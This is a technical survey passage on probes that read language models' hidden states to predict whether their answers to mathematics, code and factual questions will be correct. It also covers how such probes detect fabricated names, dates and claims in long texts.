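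### Mathematics with working

Probes predict success on mathematics better when they are trained on it and the model is allowed to reason. Afzal, Chechik and colleagues (2025, *Knowing Before Saying*) let Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B write up to 512 tokens of working on three sets of mathematics problems. They balanced each set so that half the answers were correct and random guessing would score 50%. A small neural network that read the hidden state at the last prompt token predicted success with 60% to 76.4% accuracy.

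Most of that was also available from the text. A classifier of the same design reached 53.5% to 69.1% using representations from BERT instead. Hidden states added 1.6 to 7.3 percentage points, and with 1,000 test problems per set, the smallest gaps could be due to chance.

### Human difficulty and the model's own success rate

A problem can be hard for people and easy for a model, or the reverse. *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are* (Lugoloobi and Russell, 2025) compared the two kinds of difficulty across 60 models. The best probes' predictions had a rank correlation of 0.88 with human difficulty and 0.58 with difficulty for language models. But the human ratings were for competition problems and the model ratings were for GSM8K, so the different questions could explain the gap. The model ratings were also based on how other language models had done, rather than the one being probed.

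Lugoloobi and colleagues fixed both issues in 2026. They used about 4,000 problems from the American Mathematics Competitions (AMC), each with a difficulty rating estimated from secondary school students' results. They also used repeated samples to estimate each model's success rate on the same problems.

They trained one linear probe to predict the human rating and another to predict the success rate, both from the same hidden states. They scored each probe by Spearman correlation, which compares two rankings and is 1 if they agree perfectly and about 0 if they are unrelated. One text baseline used only the number of words in the question. The other, TF-IDF, used the words themselves, giving more weight to those that are rare in other questions. Users can set the reasoning effort of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b to low, medium or high.

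| Target and method | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | gpt-oss-20b, low | gpt-oss-20b, medium | gpt-oss-20b, high |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Human difficulty, linear probe | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Human difficulty, words | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Human difficulty, length | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Success rate, linear probe | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
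| Success rate, non-linear probe | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.11 |
| Success rate, words | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.42 | 0.31 | 0.25 |
| Success rate, length | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.19 |

The linear probe beat both text baselines on both targets. Question length was a weak predictor, so beating length alone is weak evidence for a probe. The words in a question were much better predictors, especially of human difficulty.

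In every case, the probes predicted human difficulty better than they predicted the model's own success rate. Part of this gap may come from the labels. The human ratings draw on many students, while the success rates for gpt-oss-20b come from five samples per problem and can take only six values. At high effort the model solved about 84% of the problems by majority vote, so many success rates must have been tied at or near the maximum. Noise and ties both limit the correlation that even a perfect probe could reach. But the gap was still 0.21 to 0.23 for the Qwen models, which had 50 samples per problem.

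At each level of reasoning effort, the probe trained on gpt-oss-20b's outcomes predicted the model's failures on the AMC problems better than human difficulty ratings did.

### Does more reasoning make success harder to predict?

Lugoloobi and colleagues also trained probes to predict whether a majority vote over five answers would be right. When they raised gpt-oss-20b's reasoning effort from low to high, its accuracy rose from 86.6% to 92.0%, while the linear probe's AUROC fell from 0.78 to 0.64. A non-linear probe, a small neural network with one hidden layer, still reached 0.76 at high effort. They suggest that the information remains in the hidden states but is no longer linearly readable.

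The two halves of this result come from different data. The accuracies are for MATH, a set of competition problems. The AUROCs are averages over MATH, GSM8K and the 30 problems of AIME 2025, a harder competition. The results for the separate test sets look quite different:

| Test set | Problems | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| MATH | 5,000 | 0.848 | 0.842 | 0.855 |
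| AMC (not in the average) | 2,975 | 0.793 | 0.735 | 0.691 |
| GSM8K | 1,319 | 0.767 | 0.660 | 0.680 |
| AIME 2025 | 30 | 0.731 | 0.600 | 0.375 |

On MATH, where accuracy rose to 92.0%, the probe did not get worse. Much of the fall in the average comes from AIME 2025, where the model failed on only two problems at high effort. Two failures and 28 successes make 56 pairs, and the probe ranked 21 of them correctly. Different scores for those two problems could have produced almost any AUROC. Without AIME, the average falls from 0.81 to 0.77.

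The fall of 0.10 on AMC is more reliable and needs an explanation, because the test set is large and still contained nearly 500 failures at high effort.

The probe may have had too few failures to learn from. The AMC training set has only 640 problems. If the model was as accurate on these as on the test set, it failed about 250 at low effort and 100 at high effort. MATH has 6,000 training problems, which would give about 480 failures even at high effort, and the AUROC on MATH held steady. This fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, since the two sets differ in other ways. Training the probe on the same number of failures at each level of effort would test the explanation directly.

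The remaining failures may also be harder to predict. At low effort, gpt-oss-20b tends to fail on problems that people find hard, so any sign of difficulty helps to predict failure. At high effort it solves many of those problems, so those signs become less useful. The correlation between the probe's predictions and human difficulty fell from about 0.65 to 0.45 as effort increased. The hidden states reflected human difficulty just as well as before, at 0.83, and the model still wrote longer chains of thought for problems that people find hard. The word baseline's accuracy on AMC also fell, from 0.69 to 0.63. Since this baseline doesn't use hidden states, at least part of the probe's loss of accuracy probably comes from a change in which problems the model fails, rather than a change in its hidden states.

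There is little evidence that the information is still there in a non-linear form. The non-linear probe's 0.76 depends on AIME 2025, where it scored 0.858 on the same 56 pairs. At high effort, it scored lower than the linear probe on MATH (0.823 against 0.855) and GSM8K (0.610 against 0.680). It was also much worse at predicting success rates on AMC, with a correlation of 0.11 against the linear probe's 0.40. These results don't rule out a non-linear signal, because a more flexible probe needs more data.

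Finally, the outcome might depend on chance during reasoning, which no probe could predict from the question. In *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, Bulut (2026) measured how well the problem alone predicts the outcome. Bulut predicted the success of each of 192,315 attempts by DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model, from the success rate of the model's other attempts at the same problem. The AUROC was 0.873, even though most problems had only one other attempt. In a second dataset, where a smaller reasoning model attempted 128 MATH problems 256 times each, the AUROC was 0.981.

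On these mixed sets of problems, then, a perfect pre-generation probe could do very well, because chance during reasoning would cause little error in its predictions. But Bulut's result doesn't show that the hidden states contain the necessary information before the model starts writing. A model may reliably solve a problem by working through it, even if nothing in its hidden state beforehand indicates that it will succeed.

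Comparisons between models give mixed evidence on whether reasoning training makes success harder to predict. On MATH, the probe's AUROC was 0.846 for Qwen2.5-Math-7B and 0.739 for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a related model trained on a reasoning model's output. But the AUROC was 0.842 for gpt-oss-20b at medium effort, which had the same accuracy as the DeepSeek model, 91.4%. Long reasoning and high accuracy therefore don't in themselves prevent a probe from predicting success on these problems.

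### Predicting whether code will work

Code is convenient for this research because tests can automatically label a program correct or incorrect. In *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, Carlo Di Cicco used 444 tasks from LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming contest problems. Qwen3-4B-Instruct's first attempt passed the tests on 40.1% of the tasks. A linear probe on the hidden state at the last prompt token predicted which tasks the model would pass with an AUROC of 0.881, averaged over 50 random splits of the data.

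Longer prompts tend to describe harder tasks, and prompt length alone gave an AUROC of 0.657. To remove its effect, Di Cicco fitted a straight line to each of the 2,560 numbers in the hidden state, predicting that number from the length of the prompt, and kept only what the line didn't explain:

h′ⱼ = hⱼ − (aⱼ + bⱼ × length)

A probe trained on these adjusted hidden states still reached 0.842, so length explains only a small part of the signal. But the adjustment removes only the effect of length. The tasks range from easy to hard, so a probe could still do well by recognising the type of problem or the algorithm it calls for.

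A stronger text baseline on the same benchmark suggests that this matters. Lugoloobi and colleagues predicted whether at least one of five programs would pass. For Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, a linear probe reached an AUROC of 0.91 and the word baseline 0.86. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, the word baseline did slightly better than the probe, with 0.83 against 0.81. For gpt-oss-20b, the probe reached 0.71 at low reasoning effort and 0.69 at high, and the share of tasks solved also hardly changed.

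Simple measures of difficulty can even predict success better than a probe. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026), models wrote the conclusion that follows from a set of premises. A baseline with four features, including the number of premises, the depth of the reasoning and the length of the prompt, predicted success better than every pre-generation probe when both were tested on data unlike their training examples.

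## Why have most studies used short answers and instruction-tuned models?

Until early 2025, nearly all research on correctness probes used short answers or single statements, and models that did not reason at length. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues wrote in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (September 2025) that most earlier work on detecting fabricated content had focused on short factual questions. David made a similar observation about probes that predict correctness early in *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models* (2025). Both were presenting work on longer outputs, so they had a reason to stress the gap, but the earlier studies support their observations.

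Studies began to probe reasoning models in April 2025, when *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right* by Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested six of them. Later examples include *Can LLMs Predict Their Own Failures?* by Ghasemabadi and Niu (2025), *Streaming Hallucination Detection in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* by Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026), *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) and *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* by Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026). Other studies have continued to use instruction-tuned models. *Masked by Consensus* by Ashuach, Ein-Dor and colleagues (2026), for example, used them for most of its tests.

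| Date | Study | Models | Typical output | Unit labelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dec 2022 | Burns and colleagues | UnifiedQA and others from before chat models | None; probe reads a question with "Yes" or "No" | Statement |
| Apr 2023 | Azaria and Mitchell | OPT-6.7b, Llama 2 7B; base | None; probe reads one sentence | Statement |
| Oct 2024 | Orgad and colleagues | Mistral-7B, Llama-3-8B; base and instruction-tuned | Short free response | Answer |
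| Mar 2025 | Gekhman and colleagues | Three of 8B–9B or similar; instruction-tuned | A name | Answer |
| Apr 2025 | Zhang and colleagues | Six, 1.5B–70B; reasoning | Thousands of tokens | Intermediate answer |
| Sep 2025 | Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues | Six, 7B–70B; one is a reasoning model | A name, year or number | Answer |
| Sep 2025 | Obeso and colleagues | Five, 7B–70B; instruction-tuned | Several paragraphs | Entity, such as a name or date |
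| Nov 2025 | David | Qwen3-8B, reasoning; Llama-3.1-8B, instruction-tuned | Up to 512 tokens | Trace |
| Dec 2025 | Ghasemabadi and Niu | Five, 1.7B–20B; four reasoning, one instruction-tuned | Up to 12,000 tokens | Trace |
| Jan 2026 | Lu and colleagues | Two instruction-tuned, one reasoning; 7B–8B | 18 to 32 sentences on average | Step, and trace so far |
| Apr 2026 | Ashuach and colleagues | Three of 7B–9B, instruction-tuned; Qwen3-32B | Trivia or maths answer; probe reads only the question | Answer |
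| May 2026 | *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* | Nine, 1.5B–72B; instruction-tuned and reasoning | Chain of thought | Trace |
| Oct 2026 | Subhnil and colleagues | Qwen3-4B and 8B; reasoning | Up to 16,000 tokens | Trace and step |
| Nov 2026 | Bhandari and colleagues | Three, 2B–3B; instruction-tuned | Trivia answer | Answer |

None of the four studies before April 2025 used a reasoning model, but at least seven of the ten since then did. These 14 studies are a selection, so their proportions may not hold for the whole field. They suggest that the claim that most studies use short answers and instruction-tuned models fits the literature as a whole better than the work of the past year.

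### Short answers are easy to label

A short factual answer usually contains one fact, so a program can label it by searching for the reference answer. This can still fail, as when the matching rule used by Bhandari and colleagues counted requests for clarification as wrong. These requests made up 21.7% of Llama-3.2-3B's responses on PopQA, a set of questions about obscure people and things, but less than 1.4% of responses on TriviaQA for all three models.

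A page of prose may contain dozens of facts, some right and some wrong, so a single label for the page gives little information. Obeso and colleagues had a stronger model search the web to check each name, date and citation. Lu and colleagues had Claude 4.5 label about 200,000 reasoning steps.

Subhnil and colleagues wanted to know at which points in a failed trace the model could still have reached the right answer, and labeling those points took even more compute. They had the model continue from about 60% of the steps, at least eight times each. For a trace with 20 steps, that is nearly 100 continuations of up to 4,096 tokens each.

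But the cost of labels doesn't explain why researchers avoided long mathematical reasoning. If a problem has a numerical answer, a program can check it however long the working is. Ghasemabadi and Niu labelled all their training data this way, without human annotators.

### They have an obvious token to read

In a short answer, the last token and the exact answer token are natural places to read the hidden state, but in a long trace the model may propose and abandon several answers. Zhang and colleagues split each trace wherever words such as "wait" or "alternatively" suggested a new line of reasoning. They then used Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash to find the answer in each part, and read the hidden state at the end of that part.

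Averaging the hidden states of all the tokens avoids having to choose a single token. But Lu and colleagues point out that each new step changes the average less as the trace grows. If all steps are equally long, the second step makes up half of the average when it is added, and the thirtieth only about 3%. A mistake late in the trace would therefore barely change the probe's input.

Long traces also make it easier to read the wrong token. Subhnil and colleagues meant to read a token from the final step, but in about half of their traces they read one from an earlier step.

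### They take little storage

Suppose a model has 32 layers and each hidden state has 4,096 numbers, stored in two bytes each. The hidden states for one token then take up:

32 × 4,096 × 2 = 262,144 bytes, or about 0.26 MB

A ten-token answer takes 2.6 MB, and a trace of 12,000 tokens takes 3.1 GB. A thousand of those traces would fill 3.1 terabytes.

Researchers can save only some of the hidden states from a trace. Saving them for one token at every layer takes 0.26 MB, however long the trace is, and saving them for every token at one layer takes 98 MB for a 12,000-token trace. Storage becomes a problem when researchers don't yet know which token and layer to use and want to compare them all.

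Three studies of long traces, by Ghasemabadi and Niu, by Zhang and colleagues, and by David, used hidden states from only the last layer. Ghasemabadi and Niu did this to avoid storing states from the other layers for every token. On short factual answers the last layer is often not the best, so these studies may have underestimated the signal of correctness in hidden states. Subhnil and colleagues compared layers and chose the 23rd and 24th of Qwen3's 36.

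Researchers can store many more examples in the same space when answers are short. Bhandari and colleagues had up to 1.22 million training examples per layer, and even these did not all fit in memory at once.

### Open-weight reasoning models are recent

Outside researchers could not probe OpenAI's o1, the best-known early reasoning model, because its weights are closed. Open-weight reasoning models became common only in 2025, after the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1 and a set of smaller models trained on R1's output. Researchers working from 2022 to 2024 therefore had little choice but to study short answers and instruction-tuned models. *ChainSearch* (2026) instead trains small reasoning models from scratch on an artificial search task.

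Reasoning models take more compute to run because they write much longer answers. In November 2026, Bhandari and colleagues sampled 32 answers to each of 20,000 training questions. That would be 6.4 million tokens at ten tokens per answer, but 7.7 billion at 12,000. Availability no longer explains the choice, since DeepSeek's smallest distilled reasoning model has 1.5 billion parameters, fewer than any of the models they used.

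David, an independent researcher, says he tested only two models because his computing resources were limited. Larger studies are manageable with more resources. For example, Subhnil and colleagues collected 144,000 traces from each of their two models.

### Strong models make few mistakes on standard tests

Training a probe requires wrong answers as well as right ones, and language models get many trivia questions wrong. Even Qwen3-4B-Thinking, a reasoning model, got 45% of TriviaQA questions wrong in tests by Ghasemabadi and Niu.

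Standard mathematics sets supply fewer wrong answers for training. Zhang and colleagues found that R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, one of the models they tested, got about 84% of its intermediate answers right on GSM8K and MATH. On the harder AIME problems it got 55% right, a much better balance for training, but the test set had only 30 problems, and only 25 of them gave usable traces. Subhnil and colleagues addressed this shortage by gathering almost 36,000 hard problems.

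### Token limits can distort the labels

Researchers have to set a maximum length for each response, and a limit that is more than enough for one task can be far too low for another. In *DiffAdapt* (2025), the longest responses from Qwen3-4B were about 1,500 tokens on GSM8K and 18,000 on AIME 2024. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes how researchers apply a limit copied from a non-reasoning model to a reasoning model, cut off its response before it finishes, and record a failure.

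Kirin's results on school mathematics showed how much a low token limit can distort labels. A high limit doesn't always remove the problem. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) used a limit of 32,768 tokens. Fewer than 1% of responses reached it on MATH problems, but 7% to 11% of the reasoning models' responses did on AIME.

Of the 1,500 responses, 566 reached the 512-token limit. If David counted unfinished responses as wrong, the probe may have partly learned to detect long solutions.

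Leaving out unfinished responses causes a different problem. Ghasemabadi and Niu removed every response without a valid answer. For Qwen3-8B on competition mathematics, they removed 36% of the responses, while only 14% contained a wrong answer. The 12,000-token limit is the likely cause, since under 2% of the same model's trivia responses lacked an answer. Their mathematics results for this model therefore exclude most of its failed attempts.

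### Output length and kind of model are separate

An instruction-tuned model can write a long essay, and a reasoning model can answer in one word if researchers make it skip its reasoning. The four combinations all have some evidence:

| | Short output | Long output |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction-tuned model | Orgad and colleagues; Gekhman and colleagues; Bhandari and colleagues | Obeso and colleagues (factual prose); Lu and colleagues (step-by-step reasoning) |
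| Reasoning model | Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues (numbers without working); Campos and colleagues (Yes or No) | Zhang and colleagues; Ghasemabadi and Niu; Subhnil and colleagues |

Short outputs from reasoning models are the combination with the least evidence. Asking a trivia question isn't enough to get a short output, because these models normally reason before they answer. Both studies in the table made the model answer immediately, which is not how people usually use it.

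Few researchers have changed the kind of model while keeping everything else the same. Zhang and colleagues compared R1-Distill-Llama-8B with the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on MATH. The probe did much worse on the instruction-tuned model, and they suggest that training on long chains of thought may strengthen the signal. But the instruction-tuned model also wrote shorter solutions, which could explain some or all of the difference.

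Ghasemabadi and Niu found smaller differences in a better-matched comparison, which tested a reasoning and an instruction-tuned version of Qwen3-4B with the same token limit. On competition mathematics, their classifier, which reads both hidden states and attention patterns, had an AUROC of 0.96 for the reasoning model and 0.93 for the instruction-tuned one. The figures were 0.89 and 0.86 on trivia, and 0.82 and 0.74 on MMLU-Pro, a set of academic multiple-choice questions. The two models may still have written responses of different lengths, and they made different mistakes.

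Reasoning before the answer may also affect detection when the model stays the same. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Obscures Hallucination Cues in Large Language Models* (2025) suggests that prompting a model to reason first can change its internal states in ways that make existing detection methods less effective. Lugoloobi and colleagues varied the amount of reasoning within gpt-oss-20b, but they applied their probe only to the question, so their results don't show how well a probe works on the reasoning itself.

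### What short answers can't establish

A high AUROC on trivia doesn't show that a probe can find the false claims in a long text. Obeso and colleagues found that probes trained on short answers did worse on long texts than probes trained on long texts. Studies of short answers also don't establish which token or layer to read in a trace where the model changes its answer several times.

Studies of short answers also don't reliably show whether probes work on reasoning. *Hallucination Detection via Internal States and Structured Reasoning Consistency* (2025) describes probing as effective for factual errors but ineffective for mathematical reasoning. Yet *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* reports an AUROC of 0.95 for predicting whether a chain of thought is correct.

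If a probe works on an instruction-tuned model's trivia answers but fails on a reasoning model's mathematics, the cause could be the models' training, the length of the answers, the subject or the share of wrong answers. We can't tell which by comparing only those two cases.

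## What changes when the output is a long text with many claims?

If a text makes 40 claims and each one is right 95% of the time, independently of the others, the chance that the whole text is right is:

0.95⁴⁰ ≈ 0.13

If each of a text's 40 claims has an independent 5% chance of being wrong, the text will contain two wrong claims on average. A label that calls a text correct only when every claim is correct would mark about 87% of such texts as wrong, without showing which claims are wrong. Mistakes in real texts probably cluster, because a model that invents one detail about an obscure person may well invent others, so the share of texts without errors should be somewhat higher than 13%.

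One option is to loosen the rule. *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (Fujikawa and Sato, 2026) studied answers with a median length of about 740 tokens. It counted an answer as hallucinated (containing made-up content) if at least 10% of its names, dates and similar details had no support in a web search. Under this rule, an answer with 13 such details passes with one unsupported detail and fails with two.

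Probes that read a single token did badly on these labels. For Llama-3.3-70B, Azaria and Mitchell's classifier had an AUROC of 0.64, a last-token probe 0.63 and a semantic entropy probe 0.53. On short TriviaQA answers from the same model, the three reached 0.91, 0.93 and 0.87. Classifiers that combined all the tokens of the long answers reached 0.74, so some of the signal was at positions the single-token probes did not read.

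### Labelling names, dates and citations

The alternative is to label parts of the text. Individual claims are hard to label in the text because systems that check claims usually rewrite each one as a separate statement, which then no longer matches particular tokens. *HalluEntity* (Yeh, Kamachee and colleagues, 2025) argued for labelling entities instead, such as people, places and dates. Obeso and colleagues adopted this idea because an entity has a clear beginning and end, so a probe can score it as soon as the model has written it.

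Their questions came from LongFact, a set of 2,280 prompts that ask for detailed factual answers, and LongFact++, a set ten times larger that they built. LongFact++ adds biographies, requests for citations and questions about well-known court cases. Each prompt also told the model to give as many specific details as possible, which probably produces more fabrication than ordinary questions do.

Claude 4 Sonnet, a stronger model with web search, then copied every entity from each answer word for word, looked for evidence and labelled the entity "Supported", "Not Supported" or "Insufficient Information". An entity had to be right in its context, so a real date attached to the wrong event counted as an error. Obeso and colleagues treated entities with either of the last two labels as fabricated. A true but obscure detail can therefore get the same label as a fabricated one, and a probe trained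 on these labels may partly learn to recognise obscurity.

The labels are noisy in other ways too. A person who checked 50 entities agreed with Claude on 84% of them. In a second test, the team had a model rewrite Wikipedia passages and insert 904 errors. Claude caught 729 (80.6%) but also flagged 15.8% of the entities it extracted from unaltered parts of the text. Replacing Claude 4 Sonnet with the larger Claude Opus 4 changed the probes' AUROC by only about 0.01, though two models from the same company may share some mistakes.

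### From entities to tokens

Each token in a fabricated entity gets the label 1, and all other tokens, including those in supported entities, get 0. A high score therefore indicates an error, whereas in earlier sections it indicated correctness.

The linear probe is the usual logistic regression, applied to the hidden state of every token at a layer about 95% of the way through the network. The difficulty is that most tokens in a wrong entity may be harmless. In "born in 2002", perhaps only the final digits are false, but all the tokens have the label 1. Obeso and colleagues dealt with this by combining two penalties:

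loss = (1 − ω) × [sum over tokens of cᵢ · BCE(yᵢ, pᵢ)] + ω × [sum over entities of BCE(yₛ, highest p in the entity)]

Here p is the probe's score and y is the label. Binary cross-entropy (BCE) is −log p when the label is 1 and −log(1 − p) when it is 0. The weight cᵢ is 10 for tokens in entities and 1 for the rest, so that the many ordinary tokens don't dominate the loss. During training, ω rises from 0 to 1, which shifts the emphasis from single tokens to whole entities.

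Suppose the three tokens of a fabricated entity score 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9. The token penalties, before weighting, are 2.30, 1.61 and 0.11, so they would push up the first two scores as well during training. The entity penalty depends only on the highest score, so it is just 0.11. For a supported entity, the entity penalty is small only if all the tokens score low. In testing, an entity's score is also its highest token score.

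Obeso and colleagues also trained a version with low-rank adapters (LoRA), small trainable matrices added to the layers below the probe. Because training can then change the hidden states to make errors easier to detect, this version, like P(IK), isn't strictly a correctness probe.

Changing the model can also damage its writing. With the default settings for Llama-3.1-8B, a judge model preferred the altered model's answers to the original's in only 34.4% of comparisons, where 50% would mean no difference. Penalizing changes to the model's next-token probabilities raised this to 52.8% and lowered the AUROC on LongFact only from 0.894 to 0.890. The linear probe, which does not change the model, had an AUROC of 0.854.

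### Results on long texts and short answers

The main tests used two instruction-tuned models, and the training data contained about 25,000 labelled responses from five models. The table gives AUROCs for distinguishing fabricated entities from supported ones. HealthBench is a set of medical questions kept out of training. Token entropy measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens.

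| Test set and model | Token entropy | Semantic entropy | Linear probe | LoRA probe |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| LongFact, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.89 |
| LongFact, Llama-3.3-70B | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| HealthBench, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| HealthBench, Llama-3.3-70B | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| TriviaQA, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.97 |
| TriviaQA, Llama-3.3-70B | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.98 |

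On long texts, the linear probe beat both entropy measures by at least 0.11. But on trivia, plain token entropy did better than the linear probe for the smaller model. The trivia test was easier than most because it included only questions that the model had answered correctly all five times or incorrectly all five times.

Entropy probably does worse on long texts because there are many good ways to continue them. To measure semantic entropy for an entity, Obeso and colleagues cut the text just before it and sampled ten continuations. After "She was born in", a model may write a year in one continuation and a town in another, and both may be true. A trivia question has one answer, so different answers are more likely to mean that the model doesn't know it.

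The probes had one advantage in this comparison, because they were trained on thousands of Claude's labels and tested against more of them, while the entropy measures had no training. But training alone doesn't seem to explain the gap. The team also asked each model whether a sentence it had just written contained a hallucination. AUROCs were 0.81 to 0.89 on trivia but 0.58 to 0.68 on long texts, and fine-tuning the models to answer this question helped only slightly. The study had no text baseline, so it doesn't show how much the hidden states added.

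A more flexible probe might do better than a linear one. *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models* (Liang and Wang, 2025) uses the same kind of labels for Qwen2.5-7B and reports an AUROC of 0.95 for a small neural network and 0.90 for a linear probe. However, it lists identical numbers for accuracy and AUROC, which suggests a mistake in at least one of the columns.

### Training on one length and testing on the other

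Short answers take much less work to label than long texts, so probes trained on them would be useful if they also worked on long texts. Obeso and colleagues tested this with linear probes on Llama-3.1-8B. On LongFact, probes trained only on short trivia answers had an AUROC about 0.10 lower than probes trained on long texts. Adding more trivia examples improved them, but the gap remained at every training set size.

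Probes trained on long texts and tested on trivia did better than the reverse, coming within 0.05 of probes trained on trivia. Obeso and colleagues suggest that probes trained on long texts learn signs of factual error that apply broadly. They attribute the asymmetry to differences between the two kinds of data, not to a lack of capacity in the probe.

One such difference is the variety of entities. In the trivia data, each response has a single labelled entity, which is always the answer to the question. A long text has entities of many kinds in many positions, including some that merely repeat the question or an earlier sentence. Trivia training data has no examples of these, while long-text training data probably includes many sentences that resemble a trivia answer.

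### How many alarms are right?

An AUROC of 0.90 sounds high, but its practical value depends on how rare the errors are. On LongFact, with a threshold that wrongly flagged 10% of the supported entities, the LoRA probes caught 68% of the fabricated ones for the 8B model and 72% for the 70B model. Suppose a probe catches 70% at that false-alarm rate, and a set of texts contains 1,000 entities, of which 5% are fabricated:

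| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Fabricated | 35 | 15 | 50 |
| Supported | 95 | 855 | 950 |

Of the 130 alarms, 35 are right and 95 are false. A reader who saw these warnings would soon ignore them. A fact-checker might still find them useful, because checking 130 entities instead of 1,000 would find 70% of the fabrications. Of the entities that the probe didn't flag, 1.7% would be fabricated, compared with 5% of all entities.

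An error rate of 5% is realistic. In OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, a chart released with GPT-5 in 2025, 4.5% of the claims by gpt-5-thinking were incorrect, compared with 12.9% for the older GPT-4o. In OpenAI's *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)*, seven models had rates from 0.8% to 9.6% on LongFact questions without web access. As models improve, a larger share of a probe's alarms will be false if the probe stays the same. If 1% of the 1,000 entities were fabricated, the same probe would give seven correct alarms and 99 false ones, with no change in its AUROC.

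Probes are also harder to evaluate when fabrications are rare. If Claude's error rates in the Wikipedia test held for the 1,000 entities above, it would catch 40 of the 50 fabrications and wrongly flag 150 of the 950 supported entities. Most of its "fabricated" labels would be wrong, and some of the probe's apparent successes would be cases where it matched Claude's mistakes.

The problem is worse for probes that try to locate the exact token where a hallucination begins. Gupta and Buscaldi (2026), in *External Observers May See More Clearly*, tried this with SmolLM2, a small open-weight model. Such tokens made up 2.4% of all tokens in its texts. A small neural network had an AUROC of 0.90, but only 32% of the tokens it flagged were real starting points, and it missed 61% of the real ones.

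The 1,000-entity example also assumes that someone has already marked the entities, which doesn't happen in real use. Obeso and colleagues scored the probe only on entities that Claude had extracted, so an alarm on any other word didn't count against it. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) used two probes on Google's Gemma-3-12B. One finds passages that make a checkable claim, and the other reads the hidden states across each passage and estimates whether the claim is false. They found they needed both steps to detect hallucinations reliably.

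### Reading another model's text

In *Simple Factuality Probes Detect Hallucinations in Long-Form Natural Language Generation*, Han, Band and colleagues (2025) labelled claims instead of entities, and their probe gives each claim one score. They tested open-weight models with up to 405 billion parameters and report that the probes performed about as well as methods that sample repeatedly from the model, with up to 100 times less computation. The probe uses less computation because it needs only the text the model has already written. Labelling claims to train the probe takes additional work.

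The probes could also judge text from other models. A smaller open-weight model processed the text, and the probes used that model's hidden states. The method therefore works even when the model that wrote the text is closed.

Obeso and colleagues found the same thing with LoRA probes on five models. A probe's AUROC on another model's text was usually within 0.02 to 0.04 of its AUROC on its own model's text. Probes on larger models did better, and every probe detected errors more easily in text from smaller models. They suggest that a small model may lack the knowledge to confirm some true claims in a larger model's text. But the larger models also had larger adapters, which may have helped their probes.

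These results weaken the idea that such probes work through self-evaluation. If a model can detect errors in a text it did not write, the signal can't depend entirely on a trace of its own guessing. The model may be comparing the text with stored information, or it may recognise features that fabrications share, such as a very precise detail about an obscure subject. Either process could also explain most of a probe's success on text that the model wrote itself.

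The writing model may still have extra information about its own errors. The small advantage of 0.02 to 0.04 is consistent with that, but it could also come from testing a probe on the same kind of text it was trained on. Gupta and Buscaldi found that an outside model, even a smaller one, could match or beat the writing model at locating where hallucinations begin. Separating a model's information about its own errors from general knowledge requires controlled tests in which both models read the same questions.

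Probing a model's hidden states as it reads an answer detects unsupported content better than asking the model for its opinion. In *Grounding Probes*, Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski (2026) had four open-weight models read answers that other models had written from supplied documents. Probes on the reading models' hidden states detected unsupported answers with AUROCs of 0.88 to 0.89. When the researchers asked the same models whether anything in the answer was unsupported, the AUROCs were 0.42 to 0.73. So the advantage of hidden states over stated judgments appears whether a model reads its own text or another model's.

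These probes also had trouble when errors were rare. The best probe had an F1 score of 0.76 over all the answers, about 35% of which were bad. (F1 combines the share of flagged answers that are bad with the share of bad answers that are flagged, and 1 is perfect.) For the two writing models that produced bad answers only about 10% of the time, F1 fell to 0.40.

### Errors without a false entity

Many factual errors are false claims about how real things are related. One passage in the data of Obeso and colleagues says that the US Senate never ratified something "due to opposition from Senator Henry Jackson". The Senate and the senator are both real, so if the statement is wrong, the error can't be assigned to either name alone. Claude sometimes labelled the whole phrase in such cases. This catches some errors that labelling only entities would miss, but it makes the labels less consistent.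 Such phrases are a minority, since half of the labelled passages had five tokens or fewer.

Faulty reasoning between true claims is even harder to detect. Suppose a text says that a town had 12,000 inhabitants in 1900 and 18,000 in 1950, and that its population therefore doubled. Both figures may be correct, but the conclusion is false. A probe trained on fabricated entities isn't directly trained to detect this kind of error. A probe that scores the words in a text also can't flag omissions, such as a warning that a medical answer should have included.

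Texts can also contradict a document that the model was supposed to follow. In *Do Androids Know They're Only Dreaming of Electric Sheep?*, CH-Wang, Van Durme and colleagues trained probes to mark such passages. The probes worked well on familiar tasks but transferred poorly to others. In a later paper, *Temporal Multi-Signal Fusion for Token-Level Hallucination Detection* (2026), linear probes on the hidden states of single tokens had AUROCs of only 0.54 to 0.57 on answers from Mistral-7B, even on familiar material. A method that used no hidden states reached 0.77 to 0.83.

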